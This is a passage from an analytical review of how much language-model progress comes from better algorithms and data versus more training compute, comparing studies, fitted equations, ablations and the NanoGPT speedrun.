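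The fit can't support the conclusion that nearly all the progress came from using text more efficiently, though these numbers imply it at face value. The combined rate is reasonably stable, but neither p nor q is distinguishable from zero by itself, and when one comes out higher in a refit, the other comes out lower.

The estimated combined rate stays fairly similar when the method changes. Ho and colleagues tried about 90 versions of the equation and tested how well each predicted the performance of models left out of the fit. The ten best versions give a median halving time of 7.8 months. A cruder check uses no equation and tracks the compute used by later models that matched a particular older one. It gives halving times of 5.9 months for the performance of GPT-2, 6.9 months for Gopher and 14.9 months for Megatron-LM, an Nvidia model from 2019.

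The uncertainty is much larger than the usual summary of "three times a year" suggests, and it grew between versions of the paper. The preprint gives a 95 per cent interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months for the halving time. In the December 2024 NeurIPS version, Ho and colleagues give a 90 per cent interval of about 2 to 22 months. A 90 per cent interval is normally narrower than a 95 per cent one, so the change is larger than it looks, although Epoch AI labels the later interval 95 per cent too. Anson Ho, the paper's joint first author, later said the wider interval came from updated data. Expressed as annual gains, the range was 1.8-fold to 6.4-fold in the preprint and 1.5-fold to 64-fold in the later version, so nearly all the widening is at the fast end.

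Small differences in an annual rate also compound. Ho and colleagues calculate that, at their central rate, software progress between 2014 and 2023 had the same effect as a 22,000-fold increase in compute. They warn against taking this figure literally, since they find no gain of even 10,000-fold in their data.

### How a Shapley value divides the credit

The claim that compute contributed 60 to 95 per cent of the progress comes from the same fitted equation, combined with Shapley values. Suppose an old model has a perplexity of 100 and a new one, with better software and more compute, has a perplexity of 25. The fitted equation also predicts the two combinations that nobody built:

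| | Old compute | New compute |
|---|---|---|
| Old software | 100 | 40 |
| New software | 70 | 25 |

If compute is counted first, it lowers perplexity by 60 points (from 100 to 40) and software lowers it by another 15. If software is counted first, it lowers perplexity by 30 points (from 100 to 70) and compute lowers it by another 45. Each factor's average contribution across the two orders is its Shapley value, which is 52.5 points for compute and 22.5 for software, or 70 and 30 per cent of the 75-point improvement.

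Ho and colleagues did this with four factors, which can come in 24 different orders. Two of the factors are scale (more parameters and more text), and two are efficiency (better use of each). They repeated the calculation for a dozen pairs of models. Adding up the two kinds of factor gives these shares for four of the pairs:

| Older and newer model | More parameters and text | Better software |
|---|---|---|
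| Recurrent network (2012) to LSTM (2016) | 59% | 41% |
| Recurrent network (2012) to GPT-3 | 81% | 19% |
| LSTM (2016) to GPT-3 | 89% | 11% |
| Transformer (2018) to GPT-2 (2019) | 95% | 5% |

The range of 60 to 95 per cent is the spread between pairs of models, not a margin of error, and each percentage has its own uncertainty. Much of the spread arises because software improves by a fixed proportion each year in the equation, so its contribution depends on how many years separate the two models. GPT-2 came only a year after the 2018 transformer but was much larger, so the equation was bound to attribute nearly all the improvement to scale. Software's low share in that row is not evidence that researchers had run out of ideas. When Ho and colleagues tested whether software progress had slowed after particular years, they found no sign that it had, and if anything the rate rose slightly.

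These shares also can't be more reliable than the equation. Nobody trained the 2012 recurrent network with GPT-3's compute, so its perplexity at that scale is an extrapolation across many orders of magnitude.

### The problem of good laboratories

The equation assumes that every model published on the same date has equally good software. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that this is false and that the error doesn't average out. Laboratories test their methods in small experiments before deciding how much compute to spend. If the quality of a laboratory's software influences that decision, the estimate will be biased.

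Attempts to separate algorithms from compute can go badly wrong. For example, two laboratories might each become three times more efficient in a year and use ten times more compute than the year before, while the stronger laboratory also has a larger budget.

| | Compute | Efficiency | Effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker laboratory, year 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Stronger laboratory, year 1 | 10 | 3 | 30 |
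| Weaker laboratory, year 2 | 10 | 3 | 30 |
| Stronger laboratory, year 2 | 100 | 9 | 900 |

An analyst can see each model's compute, date and performance, but not its efficiency. Two of the models, one from each year, used 10 units of compute and perform equally well. The analyst therefore concludes that there was no software progress between year 1 and year 2, when it was actually threefold.

Now suppose the stronger laboratory has less compute. In year 1 it uses 1 unit with an efficiency of 3, while the weaker one uses 10 units with an efficiency of 1. By year 2, the stronger laboratory's compute has grown tenfold and its efficiency threefold, so it uses 10 units with an efficiency of 9. The weaker laboratory's year 1 model and the stronger one's year 2 model both use 10 units. Their effective compute is 10 and 90, so the threefold gain in efficiency looks ninefold.

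If better laboratories use more compute, the method understates software progress, and if they use less, it overstates it. Both are plausible. A company that is good at collecting and processing text, and so has more data to train on, probably has good algorithms too. But a company with better algorithms may be able to release the leading model without a huge training run, so it has less reason to pay for one. Whitfill's simulation uses the dates and dataset sizes from the language-model study. In it, the method estimates a true gain of 45 per cent a year as 16.5 per cent when the correlation between quality and dataset size is 0.5, and as 93 per cent when the correlation is −0.5. These figures depend on how much laboratories are assumed to differ.

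Whitfill offers some evidence that this bias may have led the study to give software far too much credit and compute too little. The exponent b for data is about 0.37 in controlled experiments, where the software stays the same, but 0.040 when estimated from published models. Since the growth of data efficiency is q/b, using the experimental value would cut it about ninefold, from 0.90 to 0.10. The yearly gain in data efficiency would then be about 1.1-fold rather than 2.5-fold.

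This evidence is suggestive, but a ninefold error is hard to believe on it alone, and Whitfill calls the argument a first pass. Ho and colleagues had already noticed the gap between the exponents. They thought it came from the sizes of the models in their data, since about 80 per cent of those with known compute used between about 4 × 10¹⁷ and 10²² FLOP. In most of that range, different scaling laws have similar slopes, which makes their exponents hard to tell apart. Still, nobody has shown that the bias is small, and the developer effects in Mertens and colleagues' regression deal with only part of the problem.

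Better statistics can't fully separate the effects of algorithms and compute. Researchers need either experiments that deliberately assign compute and methods, or an event that changed how much compute a laboratory had but not the quality of its software, such as an unexpected chip shortage.

### From text prediction to benchmarks

A second weakness of the 2024 study is that it measured performance by perplexity on Wikipedia articles, which is weak evidence of whether a model can write a working program. It also deliberately left out post-training. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) instead measured performance on many tasks, using the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index.

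One study combined 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. It gives each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty, on the same scale. The expected score is 50 per cent when the two are equal, and it rises along an S-curve as capability increases relative to difficulty. This allows a model tested only on easy benchmarks to be compared with one tested only on hard benchmarks, as long as other models' scores connect the two sets.

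To separate software from compute, they used a simple relation:

capability = k × ln(training compute) + software quality

Ho, Denain and colleagues estimated k, which measures how much extra compute raises capability, by comparing only models from the same family, which Meta had trained at different sizes with the same data and algorithms. Software quality is constant within a family, so differences in capability should come from compute. Three generations of Llama, with four models each, had enough data, and the average value of k was 0.168. They then calculated the software quality of the other models and found that it rose by 0.297 units a year at the frontier. The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

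This partly answers Whitfill's objection, because differences between laboratories no longer affect k, but the estimates now depend on twelve models from one company. The first two Llama generations imply annual gains of about 5-fold and 4-fold, but Llama 3.1 implies 20-fold, and the intervals together run from 1-fold to 50-fold. Ho, Denain and colleagues were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but found no good reason to exclude it. The annual gain is so sensitive because k is in the denominator of an exponent. If compute contributes slightly less than we thought, more of the improvement must come from software, and the estimate of software progress rises sharply.

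Capability at the frontier rose by 0.55 units a year. The central estimate for software is about 0.30 of that, which leaves 0.25 for compute. This is close to the 0.168 × ln 5 = 0.27 that the equation gives if compute grew 5-fold a year. On these numbers, software contributed slightly more than half of the recent gains, a much larger share than in the 2024 study. But the range for software is 0.1 to 0.5 units a year, so its true share could be anywhere from less than a fifth to about nine tenths.

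### Prices as evidence of efficiency

*The Price of Progress* avoids the problem of secret training budgets by using public prices. The cost of achieving a given benchmark score falls 5- to 10-fold a year, which reflects cheaper chips and smaller profit margins as well as better software. The study uses only open models to remove the effect of competition, then divides by the fall in hardware prices. This leaves a gain of about 3-fold a year from better software.

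The agreement with the older figure of 3-fold is partly a coincidence, since prices reflect the cost of running a model, not training it. The two costs can even move in opposite directions. For example, training a small model on an unusually large amount of text may use more compute than necessary, but it makes the model cheaper to run. Prices are therefore useful independent evidence that software is improving quickly, but weak evidence about how much training compute a given capability requires.

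### Catching up is faster than moving ahead

The highest estimate comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher. Scher used the simple approach of Hernandez and Brown, but with recent language models and many targets instead of one. For each level of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average over several benchmarks, he listed the models that reached it with less training compute than any earlier model, and drew a line through them. On the median line, the compute needed falls 16-fold a year. An average that gives more weight to the levels Scher considered more informative falls about 60-fold. For the following year, he expected a 20-fold fall, with an 80 per cent interval of 2-fold to 200-fold.

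Some of the individual lines imply absurdly large gains in efficiency, one of them 30,000-fold a year. Epoch AI uses two models to show how this can happen. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used around a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolated over twelve months, that is a gain of 5¹², or more than 200 million-fold. But the two companies were already using different methods, and the less efficient one happened to release its model first, so the fivefold difference doesn't measure a month of progress.

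Catching up looks so fast partly because developers often spend lavishly on the first model to reach a new level, so others can then match it for less just by avoiding waste. Later developers also know that the level is attainable, can train on the first model's outputs, and can tune their models to a benchmark once it has become popular. All of this lowers the cost of reaching an old level, but much of it doesn't help developers build something better than any existing model.

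Scher's higher figure would be hard to reconcile with how fast the best models improved if it were applied to the frontier. On the Rosetta Stone scale, a 60-fold yearly gain in efficiency is worth 0.168 × ln 60 = 0.69 capability units a year. The frontier rose by 0.55 units a year over the whole period and by 0.69 after early 2024, while compute was also growing. This check is too rough to refute the figure, because most of the conflict disappears if k is as low as the Llama 3.1 models suggest. Scher presents the figure as a rate of catching up, and it may well be right for that purpose.

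The distinction also appears within a single dataset. Ho, Denain and colleagues estimated progress at 6-fold a year when they followed the most capable models, and 9-fold when they followed the models with the highest software quality, whatever their size. The ranges overlap, so the difference could be noise. The gap is larger in Mertens and colleagues' data, where the compute needed for a modest score fell 8,000-fold while the gain shared by all developers was 7.5-fold.

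We need the rate of catching up to estimate how soon a small company could train a model as good as today's best. Explaining why the best models keep improving requires the rate at the frontier, which is harder to measure because it depends on how old methods would have performed with amounts of compute that nobody tried with them.

### The estimates side by side

In February 2026 Anson Ho reviewed the published estimates for Epoch AI and gave his own best guess for software progress, which was about 10-fold a year with an 80 per cent interval of 2-fold to 50-fold. He based this figure on judgement rather than a calculation. The table sets it beside the estimates for language models. The last three columns show whether each figure counts gains from post-training, better data and distilled models as software progress.

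| Estimate | Period | Outcome | Annual gain | Post-training | Better data | Distilled models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 2012–2023 | Perplexity on standard texts | 3× (1.5–64×) | No | Yes, not separable | Not treated separately |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Models up to 2025 | Combined score on 38 benchmarks | 6× (1–50×) | Partly | Yes | No; about 5× with them |
| *The Price of Progress* | Recent models, to 2025 | Price of a fixed benchmark score, open models | 3× | Not separated | Not separated | Not separated |
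| MIRI (Scher) | 2023–2025 | Least training compute for a fixed index level | 16–60× | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Epoch AI (Anson Ho's guess) | Judgement of February 2026 | Training compute for a fixed capability | 10× (2–50×) | Yes | Yes | Not specified |

The figures in the table conflict less than they seem to. The lowest figure for training compute comes from a study of pre-training alone, and the highest from a comparison that includes everything a late developer can borrow from an early one. A figure that covers post-training should be higher than one that leaves it out, but nobody knows by how much, because developers publish too little about post-training compute for anyone to estimate a trend. Besides the roughly tenfold gain from early reasoning models, Epoch AI lists only two figures. One is an estimate that individual post-training techniques are usually worth 5 to 30 times more compute.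 The other is an informal figure of 3-fold a year from Anthropic, which gave no reasoning for it.

Comparing two models trained with similar amounts of compute gives a rough estimate of algorithmic progress. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b, released in August 2025, took about as much training compute as GPT-3 but does far better on MMLU. Epoch AI used the relation between compute and MMLU scores in OpenAI's other models to estimate an efficiency gain of 2-fold to 5-fold a year. The estimate is based on only one pair of models and one exam, but it requires very little statistical modeling.

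*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) is the most recent attempt to combine the evidence. Tadepalli pools four estimates, focusing mainly on the compute needed to run a model, and estimates that efficiency grows about 2.5-fold a year, with a range of 1.5-fold to 7.5-fold. He uses this rate to model whether AI systems that do AI research could make progress accelerate without additional chips or staff. In the model, this requires efficiency to grow faster than research effort. His central estimates of the two growth rates are 0.92 and 0.86 on a logarithmic scale, so the condition is only just met. Progress accelerates in none of his simulations with the slowest fifth of efficiency rates and in 85 per cent of those with the fastest fifth. He calculates that knowing the efficiency rate would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than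 all his other inputs together.

Because of the same uncertainty, observational studies can't yet show whether software or compute has contributed more to AI progress, though they have established that software's contribution is substantial. If training compute grows 5-fold a year, software accounts for more than half of the growth in effective compute, on a logarithmic scale, when its own annual gain is above 5-fold. Its share is 41 per cent at 3-fold a year and 59 per cent at 10-fold. Across Anson Ho's full range, from 2-fold to 50-fold, the share runs from 30 to 71 per cent.

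## Which algorithms mattered, and does their value grow with scale?

A yearly rate of software progress doesn't show which inventions produced it. One estimate is that software made pre-training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues tried to reproduce that figure from the contributions of individual inventions. In small models, the inventions together improved efficiency less than a hundredfold. Gundlach and colleagues argue that most of the rest came from two changes whose value grows as developers use more compute.

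### Removing one improvement at a time

An ablation is an experiment that removes one part of a system and measures how much worse the rest performs. Gundlach and colleagues ran ablations on a modern transformer of 3.6 million parameters, replacing its components one at a time with older ones. They compared how much compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest loss that every version reached. A model with that loss is very weak, about as uncertain as someone choosing among 200 equally likely tokens.

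| Newer component | Older component | Gain in efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation before each layer | Normalisation after each layer | 1.87× |
| AdamW optimiser | SGD optimiser | 1.67× |
| Rotary position encoding | Sinusoidal position encoding | 1.44× |
| SwiGLU activation function | GeLU activation function | 1.17× |
| RMSNorm | Layer normalisation | 1.09× |
| Newer learning-rate schedules | Older schedules | under 1.05× |

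Normalisation keeps the numbers inside the network within a steady range. The optimiser is the rule that turns errors into changes to the parameters, and position encoding gives the model each token's place in the text. None of these improvements doubles efficiency by itself. Gundlach and colleagues found a total gain of 7.9-fold when they compared the complete modern transformer with an LSTM.

They then used estimates from other papers for three improvements that are hard to test in such small models. They assumed a factor of about 3 for better datasets, 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into tokens, and 2 for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many sub-networks. Multiplying these by the 7.9 from the small-scale experiments gives about 76. The estimate of 22,000 is about 290 times larger.

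### Why the separate gains do not multiply

Most studies assume that the gains from separate changes multiply. Gundlach and colleagues tested this by reverting four components of a modern transformer at once, which produced a "Retro" transformer close to the original 2017 design. Multiplying the gains from single ablations implied that the modern version would be 3.55 times as efficient as the Retro one, but the measured gain was 1.33 times. When the step from the LSTM to the early transformer is included, the product of the separate gains is 21.7 and the measured gain is 7.9. That step contributes a factor of about 6 to both figures, so the entire shortfall comes from the four smaller changes.

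Removing one component from a finished design can hurt performance more than adding it originally helped. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might perform worse than it did in the Model T because the rest of the car doesn't suit it. Some improvements help only one architecture. The Adam optimiser makes transformers more efficient, but most of the best LSTMs used other optimisers.

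The size of the shortfall is uncertain. The 1.33 figure comes from curves fitted to many training runs, but comparing individual runs gives 2.7. By the second measure, the separate gains overstate the combined effect of the four changes by about 30 per cent instead of nearly threefold.

### LSTMs and transformers at different sizes

An LSTM reads a text one token at a time and carries forward a memory of what came before. A transformer uses attention, which lets each token draw directly on every earlier one. During training, a transformer can also process all the tokens of a passage at once. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rethinking LLM Advancement* that attention has a large overhead, which its benefits barely outweigh in small models. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM might therefore depend on the size of the model.

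To measure this, Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers with about 1.6 million to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with up to 20.5 million, all on the same collection of web text. They tuned the learning rate separately for each design. They then fitted a power law to the best loss that each design reached at each level of compute C:

loss − 1.9 = A × C^(−exponent)

The 1.9 is their estimate of the irreducible loss, and the exponent determines how quickly extra compute removes the rest.

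| Design | A | Exponent |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 39.7 | 0.067 |
| Early transformer | 74.9 | 0.089 |
| Modern transformer | 86.2 | 0.093 |

The two transformers have nearly the same exponent, so the refinements made since 2017 hardly changed how well the design scales. Training the modern transformer with the older SGD optimiser also made little difference. Of the changes tested, only the move from LSTMs to transformers altered the exponent substantially.

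### How a gap between exponents becomes a large gain

A small difference between exponents can turn into a very large difference in efficiency. Suppose an old method has a reducible loss of A × C^(−a), where C is its compute. A new method has a reducible loss of B × K^(−b), where K is the new method's compute. The two perform equally well when:

A × C^(−a) = B × K^(−b)

Solving for K gives the compute that the new method needs to match the old one:

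K = (B/A)^(1/b) × C^(a/b)

The compute-equivalent gain is C divided by K:

gain = (A/B)^(1/b) × C^(1 − a/b)

The first factor is a constant, so the gain is proportional to C^(1 − a/b). If the exponents a and b are equal, the power is zero and the gain is the same at every scale. If b is larger than a, the gain grows with compute.

For example, if a = 0.08 and b = 0.10, the power is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. Using 100,000 times more compute multiplies the gain by 100,000^0.2, which is 10. A method twice as efficient as the old one at 10¹⁷ FLOP would be 20 times as efficient at 10²² FLOP, even if nobody invented anything in between.

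In this formula, C is the compute used by the old method. A laboratory that has already adopted the new method may ask how many times more compute the old one would have needed to match its latest model. This gain grows with the laboratory's own compute to the power b/a − 1, which is 0.25 in the example and about 0.39 for the measured exponents of the LSTM and the modern transformer. At 0.39, using 100,000 times more compute for the transformer would multiply its advantage over the LSTM by nearly 90.

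### From Kaplan's allocation to Chinchilla's

The other scale-dependent change is in how developers divide compute between a larger model and more text. The scaling laws of Kaplan and colleagues implied that parameters should grow as C^0.73 and tokens as C^0.27, where C is compute. The Chinchilla results showed that the two should grow at about the same rate. With 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, Kaplan's rule gives a model of about 50 billion parameters trained on 43 billion tokens, while Chinchilla's 20 tokens per parameter gives about 10 billion parameters and 210 billion tokens. The gap between the two allocations widens as compute increases, so the benefit of switching to Chinchilla's grows.

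Gundlach and colleagues calculated this benefit from the Chinchilla formula, not from an experiment. Their equation gives a gain of about 1.2 at 10²⁰ FLOP, 3.7 at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP and 7 at 10²³ FLOP. But they used the formula's original constants, which Besiroglu and colleagues had found unreliable. With the corrected constants, the gain at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP is about 2.4.

The calculation also assumes that developers followed Kaplan's rule before 2022. Gundlach, the study's first author, acknowledges in a later essay, *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, that developers may have trained their models much less efficiently than that. In that case, the gain from better allocation was larger than calculated.

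### Rebuilding eleven years of progress

Gundlach and colleagues estimated the total gain for a compute budget of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, which they took as typical of 2023. Before rounding, the three factors in the table multiply to 3,360.

| Change | Gain at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP | Share of the logarithmic gain |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer, with Kaplan's allocation | 352× | 72% |
| Kaplan's allocation to Chinchilla's | 3.7× | 16% |
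| All scale-invariant innovations | 2.6× | 12% |
| Total | 3,360× | 100% |

The two scale-dependent changes account for 88 per cent of the total gain, measured on a logarithmic scale. The total gain is equivalent to about 2.1-fold a year, compared with 2.8-fold a year for the estimated 22,000-fold gain. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that the remaining factor of 6.5 could come from better data, better tokenisers, many small inventions that they did not test, or errors in their exponents.

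The total was 6,930 in the abstract that Gundlach and colleagues presented at ICML 2026, a leading machine learning conference, but 3,360 in the paper's November 2026 revision. The share of the scale-dependent changes is close to 90 per cent in both versions, so it is a steadier result than the total.

The budget of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP is also modest, since Chinchilla used 45 times as much in 2022. The same formulas would give a larger total gain for the biggest models of the time and a much smaller one for small training runs. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, Gundlach and colleagues estimate a total gain from algorithms of only about 20-fold. Moore's law, the long-run trend in computer hardware, would have given a gain of about 32-fold in ten years.

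These results make it even harder to divide the credit between algorithms and compute. The switch from LSTMs to early transformers produced a gain of about 6 times in the small experiments and, by extrapolation, hundreds of times at the budgets of 2023. The transformer is therefore a modest improvement if it is counted before the growth in compute and an enormous one if it is counted afterwards. Either order leaves little credit for the steady stream of smaller inventions. This supports a narrow form of the algorithmic account, in which a couple of discoveries mattered a great deal because developers could afford to use them at scale.

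### Progress measured against which baseline?

If gains depend on scale, the measured rate of software progress depends on which algorithm is used as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a laboratory that trains the same kind of mixture-of-experts transformer every year, each time with more compute. They assume that this design always needs half the compute of a dense transformer, which sends every token through the whole network, so its gain over that baseline stays at a factor of 2. But its gain over an LSTM grows by about 63 per cent a year, because the transformer makes better use of each increase in compute.

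The table shows what this looks like if the gain over an LSTM starts at 100, a number chosen only for illustration.

| Year | Gain over a dense transformer | Gain over an LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2× | 100× |
| 1 | 2× | 163× |
| 3 | 2× | 433× |
| 5 | 2× | 1,151× |

An analyst will report rapid software progress every year if they compare the models with LSTMs, but none if they compare them with dense transformers. Both calculations are correct, and the laboratory has invented nothing since year 0. A long record of rapid progress against an old method therefore doesn't guarantee improvement over the methods developers already use.

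This could explain why a single invention looked like a smooth trend. In the equation that Ho and colleagues fitted, efficiency depends on the publication date but not on scale. Compute grew nearly every year, so the transformer's growing advantage would appear as a series of yearly improvements. Their results do suggest a break. The pace of progress changed only slightly after most dates, but it was clearly faster after the start of 2017, the year the transformer appeared. They did not consider this strong evidence of an acceleration.

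The constant factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts models may be wrong. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, a 2026 commentary, cites one estimate of a 7-fold gain at 10²² FLOP and another of a 20-fold gain at 10²⁰ FLOP. In both studies the gain increases with compute. If the studies are right, the laboratory in the example would also show some progress against dense transformers. That would weaken the example but strengthen the general claim, because a third important invention would be scale-dependent. The two estimates differ widely, so the size of the effect is unclear.

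Economists have begun to use the result in models of AI research. In the usual model, capability depends only on effective compute, so better algorithms can raise it without limit even if training compute stays fixed. Cunningham and colleagues consider the opposite extreme, in which better algorithms raise capability only while there is enough training compute to make use of them. After a sudden burst of invention, capability would then stop improving until developers acquired more compute. The evidence against the usual model comes from very small AI models, so Cunningham and colleagues go too far in calling it conclusive.

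### How far small experiments can support the claim

Reviewing the first version of the paper for Epoch AI, Anson Ho objected that it extrapolated "heroically" across five orders of magnitude, and that scale-dependence might itself change with scale. The extrapolation is longer for LSTMs. If a modern transformer trained with 1.3 × 10²² FLOP is 3,360 times as efficient as an LSTM, an LSTM would need more than 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match it. That is over eight orders of magnitude beyond the largest LSTM in the study, which took about 10¹⁷ FLOP to train. Nobody knows whether LSTMs would follow the fitted line that far.

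Small errors in the exponents have large effects over such a wide range of compute. Gundlach and colleagues changed the gap between the LSTM's and the transformer's exponents by 25 per cent in each direction, keeping the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed. The total gain then ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. The upper end is above 22,000, so the study can't show that the two scale-dependent changes leave any of the gain unexplained. When they let the loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP vary, the range was 17-fold to 2.16 million-fold. The two changes accounted for most of the gain throughout both ranges.

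The margin of error on each exponent is about 0.001, but it covers only how well a line fits the points. An exponent also depends on the training text, the tokeniser and the tuning. The Chinchilla experiments, which also used transformers, gave an exponent of 0.154, far above the 0.093 found here.

The tuning of the LSTM is the weakest part of the comparison. Researchers have spent years learning how to train large transformers but have published very little about training large LSTMs. If better settings for large LSTMs exist, the true gap between the two architectures is smaller. Gundlach and colleagues did test some obvious alternatives. A two-layer LSTM did worse than the one-layer version at every size, and removing dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of the network during training, lowered the loss of a small LSTM from 6.5 to 5.9. But they acknowledge that they could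 not search for the best settings at every size. As a caution, they note that researchers long believed SGD was inherently worse than Adam for transformers, until a later study found that the right settings nearly closed the gap.

The study also leaves out much of what changed in recent years. Its figure for better data comes from other papers, and it does not cover post-training. Ho points out that the best models kept improving in a period when their training compute grew little. Scale-dependent gains in pre-training can't account for that, because those gains appear only when compute grows.

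The gains from post-training may also depend on scale, since very weak models gain little from reinforcement learning. Forethought thinks reinforcement learning probably depends strongly on scale, but notes that nobody has measured how its compute-equivalent gain changes with compute. Epoch AI cites experiments in which better reinforcement learning algorithms changed the slope of the training curve, which also suggests that the gains depend on scale.

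### A comparison at two model sizes

Sanderson and colleagues call improvements "compute-independent" if they help equally at every scale and "compute-dependent" if they help mainly at large scale. From published results, they estimated that the transformer had a compute-equivalent gain of 20 to 50. The lower figure is based on translating English into French, where the best earlier model took 7.7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP to train and the transformer took 3.3 × 10¹⁸. The upper figure compares a single large transformer with an ensemble, a group of models that work together. An ensemble uses a lot of compute for a modest improvement, so this comparison probably overstates the transformer's gain.

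They also trained small versions of GPT-2 with about 50 million and 110 million parameters and added one improvement at a time. The gain is the number of training steps the standard model took to reach a given loss, divided by the number the altered model took.

| Improvement | Expected type | Gain at 50 million parameters | Gain at 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | Compute-independent | 1.84× | 1.42× |
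| Rotary position encoding | Compute-independent | 1.87× | 1.35× |
| Both, plus FlashAttention | Compute-independent | 3.48× | 1.80× |
| Multi-query attention | Compute-dependent | 0.67× | 0.93× |
| Sparse attention | Compute-dependent | 0.52× | 0.96× |

FlashAttention computes attention to suit the memory of modern chips. Multi-query attention saves memory by sharing some calculations, and sparse attention lets each token draw on only some of the earlier tokens. Both made the smaller model less efficient and had almost no effect on the larger one. Sanderson and colleagues regard this as the expected pattern for compute-dependent methods. But neither method produced a gain at either size, so the experiment is only weak evidence that they would help an even larger model.

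The combined gain from the supposedly compute-independent improvements fell from 3.48 to 1.80 when the model roughly doubled in size, so their value does seem to depend on scale. Small experiments can therefore overstate the value of an improvement as well as understate it. The combined gains were close to the products of the separate gains (3.65 and 1.92), whereas Gundlach and colleagues' main comparison showed a large shortfall. The overlap between gains seems to depend on which changes researchers combine.

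These results are preliminary. Sanderson and colleagues stopped each run after 50,000 of the roughly 600,000 steps in a full run, so they may have measured which models learn fastest at the start. The reported figures are also inconsistent. At the larger size, the model with sparse attention reached a lower loss than the standard model (3.418 compared with 3.542). By the paper's definition, its gain should be at least 1, but the paper reports 0.96.

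### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition, provides a detailed record of improvements at one small scale. Contestants train a model with 124 million parameters, the size of the smallest GPT-2, to a loss of 3.28 on a fixed collection of web text. They all use the same eight Nvidia chips, and the fastest run wins. According to METR (2026), 36 contributors set 77 records between May 2024 and March 2026 and cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold improvement.

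METR used an AI model to help classify the records by where their ideas came from. Ideas taken directly from existing papers or software libraries produced a 6.7-fold gain, adaptations of existing ideas another 3-fold, and ideas invented in the competition 1.6-fold. Much of the improvement came from fairly shallow changes, such as a new software library or better settings. But one invention, an optimiser called Muon, was later used to train the large models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, so a small competition can produce ideas that work at large scale.

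The annual rate of progress depends on the starting date. A 31-fold gain in 22 months is about 6.5-fold a year. Gundlach instead spreads the gain over the seven years from 2019 to 2026, because the first recipe resembled that of the original GPT-2, and gets 1.61-fold a year with data and model size held fixed. METR notes that a separate analysis by Parker Whitfill found a similar rate. The longer period makes more sense for estimating the field's progress, because early contestants mostly adopted methods that other researchers had already published.

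The timing of the records supports this. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* reports that the time had already fallen to about 3 minutes by January 2025. Speed therefore improved 15-fold in the first eight months, but only about 2.1-fold in the next fourteen, or roughly 1.9-fold a year. By July 2026, improvements had become expensive. METR (2026) later estimated that each further 1 per cent takes very roughly $2,500 of human labour.

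The rate of 1.61 is close to the one Gundlach derives from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* for models trained with about 10¹⁸ FLOP. An early version of that paper estimated a 155-fold gain at this scale between 2012 and 2023, or 1.58-fold a year. The match is partly luck, because the 155-fold gain includes the switch from LSTMs to transformers, while the speedrun started with a transformer. For 2019 to 2023, which both studies cover, the ablations and scaling experiments predict a gain of only 2.85-fold, while the speedrun's average rate implies 6.77-fold. Gundlach suspects that some of the speedrun's tricks do not work in larger models and that contestants tuned their methods too closely to the target, but also that the experiments missed some real innovations.

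The speedrun is good evidence about what algorithmic insight can do on its own. Everyone uses the same text and hardware and has to reach the same loss, and the code for every record is public, so better data and larger budgets can't explain the gains. Gundlach estimates that nearly all the time saved came from needing fewer operations, and that running the same operations faster contributed only about 1.1-fold. But the public record leaves out failed attempts, so we can't tell from it how much work the successful ones took.

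A fixed target also hides any gain that grows with scale. As contestants improve, they need less compute to reach the same loss, while developers at the frontier use more compute every year. The competition therefore rewards methods that work well in short runs, including settings that help at only one model size. In tests on models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, the gains were similar to those at 124 million, though slightly smaller. These results are encouraging for the methods already in use, but they cover only about a tenfold range of model size. A method whose gains grow with scale, as the transformer's did, could look unremarkable or even lose in the speedrun and still become the most valuable one at the frontier.

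## How much "algorithmic progress" is really better data?

Contestants in the NanoGPT speedrun all train on the same text, unlike frontier developers, who constantly change theirs. Ho and colleagues' estimate of software progress includes the benefit of better text, but they left measuring that benefit to future research.

In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Beren Millidge argues that better data accounts for much of what forecasters call algorithmic progress. His main example is Alibaba's Qwen3 models, which perform far better than Meta's older Llama 2 despite having practically the same architecture and training setup. Llama 2 learned mostly from web pages with little filtering for quality, whereas Qwen3 learned from vast amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions, all close to the tasks used to judge models. Millidge thinks that even with unlimited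 text of the kind Llama 2 learned from, matching Qwen3 would take many orders of magnitude more compute.

Anson Ho of Epoch AI reaches a similar view by comparing GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, a leading Chinese open model released almost six years later. His best guess is that software became 10 times more efficient each year, or about a million times more efficient between the two releases. He doubts that the differences between the two designs can explain a gain that large.

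Neither argument measures the contribution of data. Millidge says he is relying on experience in the field, not detailed evidence. Qwen3's datasets were also larger than Llama 2's, so some of Qwen3's advantage probably comes from extra training compute. Data's share of algorithmic progress depends on what developers do to their data and how much compute each method saves.

### Filtering web text

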